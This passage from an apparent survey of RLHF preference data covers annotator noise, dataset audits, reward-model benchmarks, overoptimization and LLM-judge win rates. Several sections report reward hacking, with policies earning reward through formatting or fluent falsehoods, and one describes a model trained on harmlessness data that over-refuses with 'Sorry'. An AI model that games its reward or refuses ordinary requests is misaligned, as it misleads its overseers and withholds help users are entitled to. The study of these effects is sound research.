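$$a\,p + (1-a)(1-p) \approx 0.5 + 0.51\,(a - 0.5)$$

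The same formula covers win rates when equally noisy annotators choose between two policies' replies.

| True accuracy or win rate | What the noisy labels show |
|---|---|
| 55% | 52.5% |
| 60% | 55.1% |
| 80% | 65.3% |
| 90% | 70.4% |
| 100% | 75.5% |

Label noise shrinks every measured difference by about half, so small improvements take many more comparisons to detect. With about 400 comparisons, a measured win rate of 55% is two standard errors above an even split. If noise reduces that rate to 52.5%, it takes about 1,600 comparisons to reach two standard errors.

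These numbers depend heavily on the assumptions. If the researchers were right 90% of the time, an agreement rate of 63% would mean that the crowdworkers were right only about 66% of the time. If 26% of pairs had an obvious winner and the rest were toss-ups, annotators would still agree 63% of the time (26% plus half of 74%), but the best possible score against their labels would be 63% instead of 75.5%. And if annotators tend to make the same mistakes, they are less accurate than their agreement suggests.

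The ceiling could also be higher than 75.5%. If the researchers and workers disagreed because they consistently wanted different things, a reward model could learn what the workers wanted and predict their choices very well.

### What counts as a good label

Careful annotators can disagree without any of them being wrong. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that "helpful" can mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. One way to tell such differences from noise is to show annotators the same pair again later. Someone who makes the same minority choice twice probably has different tastes or reads the question differently, while someone who switches is adding noise. But the widely used datasets rarely have one person rate the same reply twice, as Ghafouri and colleagues note.

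Whether disagreement among annotators is a defect also depends on their role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three such roles, each with its own standard for a good label.

Under the extension model, annotators stand in for the designers, and a label is good if the designers would have given it. Coyne's example is InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI project whose researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. When selecting annotators, they used a soft cutoff of 75% agreement with their own judgments.

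Under the evidence model, labels are information about something independent of the designers' views. If they are about a fact, such as whether an answer is correct, annotators need relevant knowledge, and agreement between them is a reasonable sign of quality. If they are about what a population prefers, annotators should resemble that population or know its preferences well. A 60–40 split may then be the correct finding, and discarding it would lose information.

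Under the authority model, a label counts because of who gave it, much as a vote does. Annotators drawn at random from the public would have some authority to decide how a chatbot should behave, even where its designers disagree. Coyne argues that agreement between annotators is the wrong test here, as it is when labels are used to measure a population's preferences, because there is no reason to expect people to agree in either case.

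Coyne classes HH-RLHF as evidence because the researchers selected workers for thoughtful conversation and let them apply their own idea of helpfulness. How far the labels can be trusted depends on what they are evidence of. The 63% agreement is a warning if they are meant to identify the truly better reply, but it may simply reflect how much people differ if they are meant to show what people like. In that case, the greater weakness is that about 20 workers produced most of the data. HelpSteer3-Preference has the opposite problem, because its filter makes sense if each pair has a right answer but removes many of the pairs that would be most informative about differences in taste.

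Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate questions and choosing the role that suits each. For example, it is a matter of fact whether a chatbot made up an air fare, but it is closer to a matter of taste whether a rough estimate is more helpful than a plain "I can't look that up". A single "which is better?" label merges the two questions, and Coyne suspects that such vague instructions partly explain why agreement is so often low.

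### Audits of HH-RLHF

Agreement rates don't show which labels are doubtful, so several groups have examined the datasets directly. Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Elephant in the Room*, had GPT-4 compare the replies in each HH-RLHF pair four times. GPT-4 preferred the reply labelled as rejected at least three times out of four in 20,938 of about 76,000 training pairs (27%), and split two against two on another 2,368.

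In their counts for the helpfulness test sets, GPT-4 reversed 24% of the labels in the first tranche, 32% in the second and 45% in the third, among pairs with a clear verdict. GPT-4 and the crowdworkers therefore agreed on only 55% of those pairs in the third tranche, little more than chance. This fits Bai and colleagues' expectation that choosing gets harder as the replies improve. The labels may be least dependable for replies from the better models, which most resemble the replies that developers now want to compare.

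Liu and colleagues built a cleaned dataset from these verdicts, but a reversal doesn't prove the crowdworker was wrong. They told GPT-4 to value helpfulness and harmlessness equally, whereas workers on the helpfulness data had chosen the more helpful and honest reply. Their prompt template also lists the chosen reply first, so if GPT-4 tends to favour one position, the counts would be distorted.

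In November 2024, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) published a manual audit, *Beyond the Safety Bundle*. They read a random 10% of the 42,000 "chosen" conversations in the harmlessness part, about 4,200 in all, and sorted them into three groups:

- In 11.8%, the assistant refused for safety reasons or explained why the request was harmful.
- In 44.5%, the reply was harmless only because the assistant had failed, for example by misunderstanding the question or producing nonsense.
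- In 43.7%, the chosen reply was itself harmful, and the annotator had picked it because the alternative was worse.

They then trained a classifier on these labels to estimate the proportions in the full harmlessness dataset. The auditors labelled each conversation only once, so their agreement can't be measured. They didn't test the helpfulness data this way, and these percentages don't apply to it. But there too, a chosen reply may only be the less bad of two, and a model trained to imitate chosen replies will still learn from it.

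Chehbouni and colleagues saw this effect when they trained three small models with DPO. "Sorry" appeared in 20% of replies to the test prompts from the version of GPT-2 trained on all of HH-RLHF, compared with 0.1% for the version trained only on the helpfulness part. The first version also often responded that it didn't understand the question. They also surveyed 100 of the most relevant papers that cite the original study. Fewer than half were about safety, and most used the dataset as a benchmark for preference optimization or cited the study as background.

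In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) audited the same dataset that month for the human values it expresses. They labelled 6,501 examples by hand and trained a classifier to label the rest. Chosen and rejected texts expressed almost the same mix of values: 33.84% of the chosen and 33.71% of the rejected texts expressed "wisdom/knowledge", and 1.76% of each expressed "justice and rights". But the two texts in a pair are the same conversation up to the last reply, and the classifier processed at most 128 tokens of each, so in long conversations it may never have reached the part that differed. The similarity therefore doesn't show that annotators' choices had little to do with values. The audit is better evidence of what people asked for, which was mostly information, than of what they preferred.

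### A reward model as referee

A reward model can check far more pairs than people can. In November 2025, Djuhera and colleagues used one called FsfairX to score both replies in every pair in five open datasets. In four of these, TuluDPO, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer2 and a mixture called ORPO, it gave the chosen reply the higher score only 70 to 80% of the time. They conclude that wrongly ordered pairs are common.

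The noise formula suggests a more cautious reading. Suppose the referee and the labels agree on 75% of pairs, are equally accurate and make independent mistakes. Each is then right about 85% of the time. The label would be wrong in only half of the disagreements, or about 12.5% of all pairs, and the referee would be wrong in the other half. Both would also be wrong on about 2% of pairs, which this check cannot detect because the two agree.

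The mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because FsfairX was trained partly on UltraFeedback, one of the four datasets. Where it has learned GPT-4's habits from those labels, its scores will agree with labels that reflect them. Other mismatches may come from tied pairs in UltraFeedback or from averaging HelpSteer2's five ratings.

An audit's results can also depend heavily on which reward model checks the labels. When Liu and colleagues tested ten reward models on the first batch of their cleaned helpfulness data, accuracy ranged from 25% for Beaver-7B to 80% for Starling-34B. An auditor who relied on Beaver-7B would have judged three quarters of those labels wrong. These accuracies measure only agreement with GPT-4, whose judgments were used as the standard.

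Filtering with FsfairX helped the policies that Djuhera and colleagues trained, which is some evidence that it removes bad pairs, even if it also removes some correctly labeled ones.

### Answers without a preference behind them

All these audits assume that the annotator had a preference to report. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that this is often false. They draw on a 1964 study by Philip Converse, who found that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Such answers are called non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, without having an opinion. Later research described constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. These contain some information, but a different wording or order can change them.

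Ghafouri and colleagues looked for non-attitudes and constructed preferences in two datasets that use a 100-point scale. People rated chatbot replies in PRISM and the harmfulness of prompts in PluriHarms. In PRISM, the researchers found 44 cases in which a person had rated exactly the same prompt and reply more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences.

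Those proportions describe only the inconsistent cases. The classification is also partly circular, because the researchers call a case a non-attitude when the content gives no plausible basis for a preference. Inconsistent ratings of generic content were therefore likely to fall into that category, and all of them did. A score is also harder to repeat than a choice. Someone who scores a greeting 50 one day and 100 the next may have no fixed idea of what 50 means, but still prefer the greeting to a rude reply every time.

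The PluriHarms test also measures how inconsistent annotators affect the labels. On pairs of prompts with the same meaning but different wording, 16.7% of annotators' ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for help in sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 and a reworded version at 0. The less consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings that were 13 points lower on average. Removing the highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

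This result is about harm and may not apply to helpfulness. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one reply is clearly better, as is the case in many helpfulness pairs. Some of the link between consistency and severity could also be mechanical, because an annotator who rates everything 100 is perfectly consistent. The researchers report that the inconsistencies remain among people who pass attention checks, so carelessness does not fully explain them. They leave open whether filtering out inconsistent annotators would produce a better reward model.

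For helpfulness data, the argument applies best to pairs of responses of similar quality. An annotator who sees no real difference between them must still choose one. Anthropic dropped the weakest preferences, but this removes such choices only when the annotator reports having no strong preference.

### Which errors more data removes

If labelling errors are purely random, enough data can still recover the right order of replies, although with smaller score gaps between them. Suppose that 90% of ideal annotators would prefer reply A. With the noise estimated above, about 70% of labels favour it. The score gap that best fits those labels falls from 2.2 to about 0.87, but A still scores higher.

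Collecting several labels per pair also improves accuracy. If each annotator is right 75.5% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right about 85% of the time and a majority of five about 90%. Bai and colleagues may have seen this averaging effect in their data. Their largest reward model, trained only on crowdworkers' choices, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did.

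Adding more annotators makes the majority label less accurate when most of them tend to make the same mistake. If 60% of annotators prefer a reply with an impressive-looking web link that doesn't work, a majority of three picks the bad reply 65% of the time, a majority of five picks it 68% of the time, and a majority of 101 picks it about 98% of the time. A shared taste for long or agreeable replies would have the same effect.

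Bai and colleagues' reward models may show such a bias. On a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, a model trained on the crowdworkers' labels scored 86%, but it was confidently wrong on three comparisons. In all three, including the question about US elections, it preferred a fluent, misleading reply to an admission of ignorance. Workers who seldom checked facts would have rewarded fluent errors throughout the data, and adding more such workers would not have corrected this. The researchers suggest another possible cause, which is that people wrote the misleading election answer, whereas the model had trained only on machine-written replies.

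Random errors in the test labels lower an accurate reward model's score, and the model cannot learn to predict them from the training data. Shared errors appear in both the training and test labels, so a reward model can raise its score by learning them.

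## Testing reward models on held-out preferences

The easiest way to use a preference dataset as a benchmark is to measure a reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs. Random guessing would score 50%, and label noise usually keeps even a very good reward model well below 100%. Accuracy also depends on how the replies in the test were produced. Bai and colleagues' final reward model ranked 74% of held-out pairs correctly when the replies came from their earliest assistant, 70% when an earlier reward model had selected the replies from several candidates, and 67% when RLHF-trained models had written them.

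Accuracy also fell when the researchers kept only pairs where both replies scored highly. They point out that good replies differ in subtler ways, are rarer in the training data, and tend to have similar scores. An accuracy of 70% on good replies may therefore be more impressive than 74% on weak ones.

A reward model can predict how often these annotators will choose a reply, as well as which reply they will choose. When Bai and colleagues trained only on helpfulness data, the predicted probabilities were close to the real frequencies. For example, when the gap between two scores implied that annotators would pick the higher-scoring reply 80% of the time, they did so about 80% of the time.

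A reward model can fail to predict people's preferences when they judge replies by a different criterion from the one it was trained on. A model trained mainly on the helpfulness comparisons did much worse than chance on the harmlessness comparisons, even though similar language models had written the replies in both sets. It had learned to reward compliance, which is the wrong response to harmful requests, such as one for help planning a bank robbery.

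Held-out pairs can also be easier than the comparisons people face. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) measured a weighted kappa of only 0.49 between annotators' raw ratings. It rose to 0.88 after they dropped outlying ratings, disputed pairs and pairs whose average rounded to zero. A reward model evaluated on the remaining pairs is not tested on close calls. The same paper cites earlier NVIDIA results in which large reward models trained on HH-RLHF, OpenAssistant or the first HelpSteer scored no more than 60% on a difficult outside test, while one trained on HelpSteer2 scored over 80%. Accuracy on each dataset's own held-out pairs would not have revealed this difference, which is one reason researchers built separate tests.

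### RewardBench and its successors

RewardBench, from 2024, has 2,985 tasks, each with a prompt, a chosen reply and a rejected reply. The Chat category pairs good replies with bad ones. In Chat-Hard the two are closer in quality, and some of the rejected replies are adversarial examples. The Safety category tests whether a reward model prefers refusals when requests are unsafe but not when they are harmless, and the Reasoning category pairs correct mathematics and code with incorrect versions. The overall score is the average of the four category accuracies.

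The best of more than 140 reward models scored 94.1% on RewardBench on 1 October 2024, and by 2025 the top models were above 95%. In the HelpSteer3-Preference paper, Wang and colleagues argue that such scores no longer separate the best models, and that some of the points come from artifacts. In the mathematics tasks, the chosen replies put the final answer in a typeset box, while the rejected replies put it after the words "# Answer", so a reward model could identify the chosen reply from its formatting without checking the mathematics. GPT-4 also decided some of the correct answers in Chat-Hard, which favours reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences.

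In RM-Bench, both replies in a pair originate from the same strong model, GPT-4o. It writes the chosen reply, and the benchmark's builders insert an error, sometimes by changing a single word, to make the rejected one. People check both replies. Each reply comes in a concise version, a longer version, and a longer version with headings and lists. In the "hard" comparisons, the wrong reply is longer or more heavily formatted, so a reward model that relies on appearance should do worse than chance.

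In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested five small open reward models on the hard comparisons, and two still scored below 50%. Accuracies ranged from 45% to 60%. Much larger models do better. One of the 70-billion-parameter models that Wang and colleagues trained on HelpSteer3-Preference had already reached 80% in 2025.

JudgeBench tests whether a model can tell correct from incorrect replies on general knowledge, logic, mathematics and coding. The best reward model in the original paper got 64.3%, and Wang and colleagues raised this to 73.7%. They reached 78.6% with a generative reward model, which writes a critique before it gives a score, when they averaged the scores from 32 critiques. Even one critique takes over 100 times as much computation as an ordinary score, so the method is computationally demanding to use in RLHF.

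*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) changed both the prompts and the scoring. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are previously unreleased messages from real chatbot users. Most tasks have one correct reply and three incorrect ones, and the reward model gets a point only if it scores the correct reply highest, so random guessing would get 25%. A reward model that scored the correct reply above each incorrect one 90% of the time, independently, would get the point only 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 73% of the time.

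The six categories are factuality, precise instructions (such as answering without the letter "u"), mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and ties. A ties question, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", has several equally good answers. The reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the gap between any two correct answers, such as red and green. Ordinary accuracy tests don't penalize arbitrary preferences among correct answers.

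The top reward model in the 2025 paper scored 84.1 overall but only 66.3 on precise instructions. Later scores may not be comparable, because researchers also use the dataset as ordinary pairs of replies. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.5 under the four-reply rules but 90.1 on pairs in *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026). The two best models tested in that paper, versions of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored just over 93, so the pairwise version is already close to saturation.

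Malik and colleagues also found that reward models have more trouble with mistakes language models make naturally than with mistakes a model was told to make. Tests that rely on inserted errors, such as RM-Bench, may therefore overstate how well reward models would catch errors during training.

### Does a more accurate reward model train a better policy?

Developers mainly want these scores to help them choose a reward model for training. In 2024, Ivison and colleagues trained one 13-billion-parameter reward model on UltraFeedback and another on a mixture of six datasets. The mixture raised the RewardBench score from 61.0 to 79.8. They then used each reward model to train the same starting policy with PPO. The policy's average over their eleven benchmarks was 62.2 with the UltraFeedback reward model and 61.6 with the mixture reward model.

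A difference of 0.6 points is too small to show that the better-scoring reward model did harm, but that model didn't bring the improvement expected from a 19-point lead on RewardBench. The comparison also somewhat favoured the first model, because it had been trained only on UltraFeedback, which was also the source of the PPO prompts.

Malik and colleagues tested the link on a larger scale, in two ways. In best-of-N selection, a fixed model writes several replies (here 16) and the reward model picks one. Across 113 reward models, the correlation between the RewardBench 2 score and the quality of the selected replies was 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. They also trained policies with PPO using 17 reward models. The starting policy, an SFT model called Tülu 3 8B, averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks. These are some of the results:

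| Reward model used | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built from a Tülu model, matching prompts | 68.7 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Same, lower score | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Same, poor score | 42.0 | 49.8 | 56.4 |
| Same, worst score | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| Built from a Tülu model, different prompts | 65.6 | 49.2 | 58.5 |
| Built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

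A very bad reward model ruins the policy, so the benchmark can at least rule out some reward models. But the matched reward models that scored between about 50 and 69 all produced policies that scored between 59.5 and 60.7. The highest-scoring reward model of the 17 was the best at choosing among finished replies but almost useless for PPO. It came from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which shares a pretrained base with the Tülu policy but went through different later training. Malik and colleagues recommend applying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to one's own model instead of downloading the top-scoring one. They report the best checkpoint from each PPO setup, so these numbers don't show any decline later in training.

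Other studies also found weak links between benchmark scores and results after training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among top reward models, higher RewardBench scores went with worse results after training. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) used 17 reward models to train policies from the same Tülu starting point. Scores on a multilingual version of RewardBench explained less than 10% of the variation in the policies' results, while scores on the researchers' own cultural benchmark explained over 60%. A test that resembles the intended use may therefore predict results much better than a general one, though the team that made this comparison also designed the cultural benchmark.

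Of the three reward models used to train policies in the HelpSteer3-Preference paper, the one with the highest RM-Bench score (82.4) produced the weakest policy. That policy scored 69.8 on Arena Hard, which uses a language model to grade responses to difficult user prompts. A reward model that scored only 70.7 on RM-Bench produced a policy that scored 80.7 on Arena Hard. The comparison is imperfect because each policy was trained on its own reward model's prompts, and the prompts for the model with the highest RM-Bench score were multilingual.

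In February 2026, Lai and colleagues compared two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracies were within one percentage point of each other on three tests. When they used each model to train a copy of the same policy, the reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside benchmarks, but the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

Their explanation is that RRM-32B often reached the right verdict for a bad reason, such as preferring a sympathetic reply because it had bullet points. A policy trained on such verdicts can learn to add bullet points without being sympathetic. When Gemini 3 Pro checked the explanations against reference ones, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts on HelpSteer3 data had a mismatched explanation, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. Across the reward models they used to train policies, accuracy alone correlated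 with policy quality at only 0.22 to 0.38, while a score that also required a sound explanation correlated at above 0.9. These correlations are weaker evidence than the collapse itself, because they come from only about seven reward models, some of which had been trained to give matching explanations, and the models' accuracies were so close together that any correlation with policy quality would be hard to see.

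### Why accuracy predicts so little

Noisy labels can't fully explain why a reward model's accuracy is a weak predictor of policy improvement. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four policies with each of 13 reward models on UltraFeedback prompts, running every combination three times. They treated another reward model as the ground truth and used it both to label the test pairs and to score the trained policies, so accuracy and improvement were measured by the same standard. The correlation between the two was still below 0.4, and it was negative for some policies. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicted improvement even less well than accuracy on pairs from the training prompts.

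Part of the reason is that accuracy counts every wrongly ordered pair equally, while the effect of an error on training depends on which replies the policy tends to produce. In the simplified setting that Shang and colleagues analyse, the push that training gives a reply is its current probability times the difference between its reward and the policy's average reward. Suppose a policy produces a bad reply 80% of the time (reward 0), a mediocre one 19% of the time (reward 0.5) and an excellent one 1% of the time (reward 1). The average reward is 0.105. The mediocre reply gets a push of 0.19 × 0.395 = 0.075, and the excellent reply gets 0.01 × 0.895 = 0.009. Even with perfectly correct rewards, training therefore promotes the mediocre reply about eight times as strongly as the excellent one, and the policy can keep favouring the mediocre reply for a long time.

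Suppose the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre reply a reward of 0. It loses accuracy, because it no longer scores the mediocre reply above bad ones. But the average reward falls to 0.01, and the excellent reply becomes the only one that training makes more likely. The opposite error, giving a common bad reply a middling reward, slows the policy's improvement even if the reward model ranks the best reply first.

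Shang and colleagues used this analysis to build a version of accuracy that ignores some harmless errors. This version usually predicted the results better, but the correlations were still weak. Giving more weight to replies the policy was likely to write didn't consistently help. Nobody yet seems to have an easy and reliable substitute for training the policy and examining what it writes.

### Overoptimization

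Training also pushes a policy toward high-scoring replies, and some of those scores will be wrong. Suppose that 1% of a model's replies have a flaw that the reward model scores above everything else. Only about 2% of random pairs include such a reply, so the flaw barely affects measured accuracy. If the reward model picks the best of 16 replies, it picks a flawed one 15% of the time, and with 500 replies it does so 99% of the time. PPO applies similar pressure by making high-scoring replies more common. Past some point, the learned score keeps rising while the quality it stands for levels off or falls, which is called overoptimization.

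Bai and colleagues tested when a reward model's scores become unreliable during policy training. They split their data in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, then trained a policy against the first model and scored its replies with both. The scores stayed close until about 150,000 training samples, after which the first model scored the policy higher than the second did. The extra reward came at least partly from peculiarities of the first model. Larger reward models were more robust to this problem than smaller ones.

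This test can only detect errors that the two reward models don't share. Both halves came from the same crowdworkers and language models, so if the workers rewarded fluent falsehoods, both reward models would probably do so too, and their scores would rise together. So 150,000 samples is not a safe limit, even for that experiment. Bai and colleagues also had crowdworkers compare policies from different stages of training. The policies improved considerably, but the workers' preferences didn't match what the reward model had predicted.

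In 2023, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied the effect more systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model in place of human judges and fitted formulas for how the true score changes as a policy drifts from its starting point.

Bai and colleagues' reward model strongly preferred a fluent but wrong answer to a question about US elections. Researchers had written that answer by hand, while the replies in the held-out pairs were machine-written, so those pairs may have contained nothing that would expose the reward model's error. A policy that began to produce such answers during training would have earned a high reward for them.

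### Fresh labels

Bai and colleagues addressed this problem by continuing to collect data. About once a week, they had crowdworkers compare replies from their best policy, added the new pairs to the old ones, and trained a new reward model and a new policy. If a policy had found a way to earn undeserved reward, workers would see the resulting replies and could reject them. Because RLHF tends to make a policy's replies less varied, the researchers deployed several versions at once to keep the comparisons diverse.

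They also checked that the benefit didn't come merely from having more data. One policy used about 44,000 comparisons of the earliest assistant's replies. The other used the same number, split equally among that data, the comparisons of preselected replies, and the new comparisons of RLHF-trained models' replies. All other settings were the same. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy.

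That is good evidence for fresh data, but it is slightly weakened by how the experiment was run. A third of the mixture was preselected replies from the older model, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the policy's own replies. The researchers also think their workforce probably improved over the project, which would have made the later labels better. New labels can only correct errors that annotators notice, so if workers still don't check facts, in another week of comparisons they will again prefer replies that give the wrong number of electors.

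A frozen public dataset can't be updated with new comparisons as a policy changes. HH-RLHF includes 22,000 comparisons from Anthropic's weekly rounds of data collection, but they were current only for Anthropic's 2022 models. For anyone else's policy they are off-policy data, and they don't include judgments of the behaviors that policy has learned in order to earn reward. The held-out pairs lack these judgments too, so a researcher can't use them to decide when to stop training or to tell which of two methods has exploited the reward model more. Both questions require new judgments of the replies each trained policy writes.

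## Automatic judges and win rates

Paying people to compare every new policy's replies is slow and expensive, so researchers often use an LLM judge instead. They give the policy a fixed list of prompts and have the judge compare each reply with a baseline model's reply to the same prompt. The resulting win rate is often the main number reported in a paper on preference training.

### AlpacaEval 2, MT-Bench and Arena-Hard

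AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, chosen to resemble what people asked the web demo of Alpaca, an early open chatbot. In version 2, described in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 Turbo is both the baseline and the judge. It reads the two replies in random order and outputs a probability that the evaluated model's reply is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, so 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2 on three prompts would give 50%. GPT-4 Turbo scores 50% against itself by design. On the March 2024 leaderboard, Claude 3 Opus had 29.0%, and the weakest models had about 2%.

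*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions in eight categories, such as writing, mathematics and coding, each with a follow-up. In one, the model must write a travel blog post about Hawaii, then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. GPT-4 grades each reply from 1 to 10, and the score is the average of the 160 grades. The score is not a win rate, because replies are not compared with a baseline.

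Arena-Hard takes its prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better reply. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, started with 200,000 of these prompts. They removed duplicates, non-English prompts and longer conversations, then sorted the rest into 4,000 topics. GPT-4 Turbo gave each prompt one point for each of seven qualities it had, such as specificity and the need for specialist knowledge. The researchers dropped prompts with fewer than 6 points and topics that averaged below 5, then drew two prompts from each of 250 remaining topics.

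Arena-Hard's final 500 prompts are mostly technical problems. The topics of game development and mathematical proofs scored well, while "Flirty Texting Strategies" scored poorly. The benchmark is therefore a better guide to how a policy handles programming than everyday advice.

The Arena-Hard judge, GPT-4 Turbo by default, writes its own answer to the prompt before it rates the two replies on a five-point scale. It does this twice per prompt, once for each order of the replies, which makes 1,000 judgments per policy. The baseline is a GPT-4 model from March 2023. According to SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto by lmarena*, a summary of the project's code repository, version 2 has 500 new hard prompts and 250 creative-writing prompts, and uses GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 as judges. A policy's score on one version can't be used to predict its score on the other.

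### The length-controlled win rate

LLM judges tend to favour long replies. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and added a reworded copy of the list at the front. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time. GPT-4 did so only 8.7% of the time, but it was still sensitive to length in ordinary use. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own standard replies was 22.9% when the prompt asked it to be concise and 64.3% when the prompt asked for as much detail as possible.

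Dubois and colleagues therefore estimate what the win rate would be if both replies were equally long. They model the judge's choice with a logistic regression, which here has three terms:

$$P(\text{judge prefers the policy}) = \sigma\Big(\theta + \phi \tanh\Big(\frac{\ell_{\text{policy}} - \ell_{\text{baseline}}}{s}\Big) + \psi\,\gamma_x\Big)$$

The first term, θ, is the policy's overall advantage over the baseline. In the second, ℓ is the length of a reply, s is the standard deviation of the length differences, and φ is how strongly length sways the judge. The tanh function flattens out, so that a reply gains little by going from very long to enormous. In the third, γ is the difficulty of prompt x for the baseline, and ψ is how much that difficulty affects the policy's chances. The calculation goes as follows:

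1. Fit one regression to the judge's preferences for all models on the leaderboard, to estimate the difficulty γ of each prompt.
2. Keep those values fixed and fit θ, φ and ψ to the judge's preferences for the policy in question.
3. Set the length term to zero and predict the judge's preference on every prompt.
4. Average the predictions and multiply by 100.

Suppose θ is -0.4, φ is 1, and the policy's reply is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Suppose also that the prompt is of average difficulty, so the third term is zero. The length term is then tanh(1), or 0.76, and the regression predicts a 59% chance that the judge prefers the policy. Without the length term, the prediction falls to 40%.

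With this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate varied only from 41.9% to 51.6% between the concise and detailed prompts. The win rate of a June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose replies were little more than half as long as the baseline's, rose from 15.8% to 30.2%, and the model gained 20 places. The win rate of an open DPO-trained model with longer replies than the baseline fell from 34.9% to 30.0%.

Correcting for length can change whether a training run appears to have improved a model. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback replies that they had relabelled with a reward model. Llama's raw win rate fell from 24.5% to 22.9%, but its length-controlled win rate rose from 24.6% to 27.7%, because its replies had become shorter.

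The regression doesn't separate padding from useful detail, though. If a policy's longer replies win because they include a step that the baseline left out, the regression may attribute part of that advantage to length. It can also inflate the win rate of a policy whose replies are too short. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's replies to a few characters and left only the especially good ones whole. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but a simple version of the regression attributed the losses to length and gave 25.9%. The published method penalizes large values of φ, which lowered the figure to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

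Li and colleagues extended the idea to formatting with "style control", which adjusts for length and for the density of headings, bold text and lists. When they told Llama 3.1 70B to answer in more detail, its Arena-Hard score rose from 44.5 to 53.5 without style control but fell from 41.7 to 39.8 with it.

### Agreement with Chatbot Arena's ranking

Developers justify these tests mainly by comparing the resulting model rankings with Chatbot Arena's. The usual measure is the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. Dubois and colleagues report that length control raised AlpacaEval's correlation with the Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. Both correlations are high, and the improvement narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07).

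A high correlation is easier to reach when the models differ greatly in quality. If a test ranked 38 models correctly except that it swapped first place with second, third with fourth, and so on, it would get all 19 of those pairs wrong but still have a Spearman correlation of 0.996 with the true ranking.

Li and colleagues therefore also counted how many pairs of models each test could separate, meaning that the 95% confidence intervals of the two scores didn't overlap. They used 20 models, ranging from GPT-4 Turbo to much weaker open models such as Vicuna-33B:

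| Test | Rank correlation with Chatbot Arena | Model pairs separated | Cost per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.90 | 22.6% | $10 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 0.92 | 83.2% | $10 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.93 | 87.4% | $20 |

MT-Bench ranked the models almost as well as the other tests but separated fewer than a quarter of the model pairs with confidence. Arena-Hard's better-known figure of 98.6% was calculated after adjusting both the judge's verdicts and the human votes for style.

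The models compared in preference-training research are much closer together than these 20. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained one starting model on UltraFeedback with ordinary DPO and with a modified version, in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*. The length-controlled win rates were 13.08% and 13.90%, respectively. If every verdict were a plain win or loss, a win rate of 13% on 805 prompts would have a standard error of about 1.2 points, which is larger than the 0.82-point gap. The real uncertainty may be smaller, since both policies answer the same prompts. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) gives error margins of about 1.5 points for raw AlpacaEval 2 win rates and 2 to 3 points for Arena-Hard, so one run is not enough to establish a gain of a point or two.

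More prompts would shrink the random error, but they wouldn't correct for a judge whose preferences differ from voters'. Models from different companies differ in knowledge and reasoning, which tend to affect the verdicts of both voters and judges. Two policies trained from the same SFT model share most of their knowledge, so much of the difference between them may lie in tone, length and layout. A judge could rank GPT-4 above Vicuna, as voters do, and still favor quite different layouts.

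### Agreement with people on the same replies

Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a judge more directly by having it and 58 people, most of them graduate students, compare the same pairs of responses. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with a person on 85% of the first-turn comparisons, while two people agreed on 81%. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%. When people who had disagreed with GPT-4 read its explanation, they called its judgment reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%.

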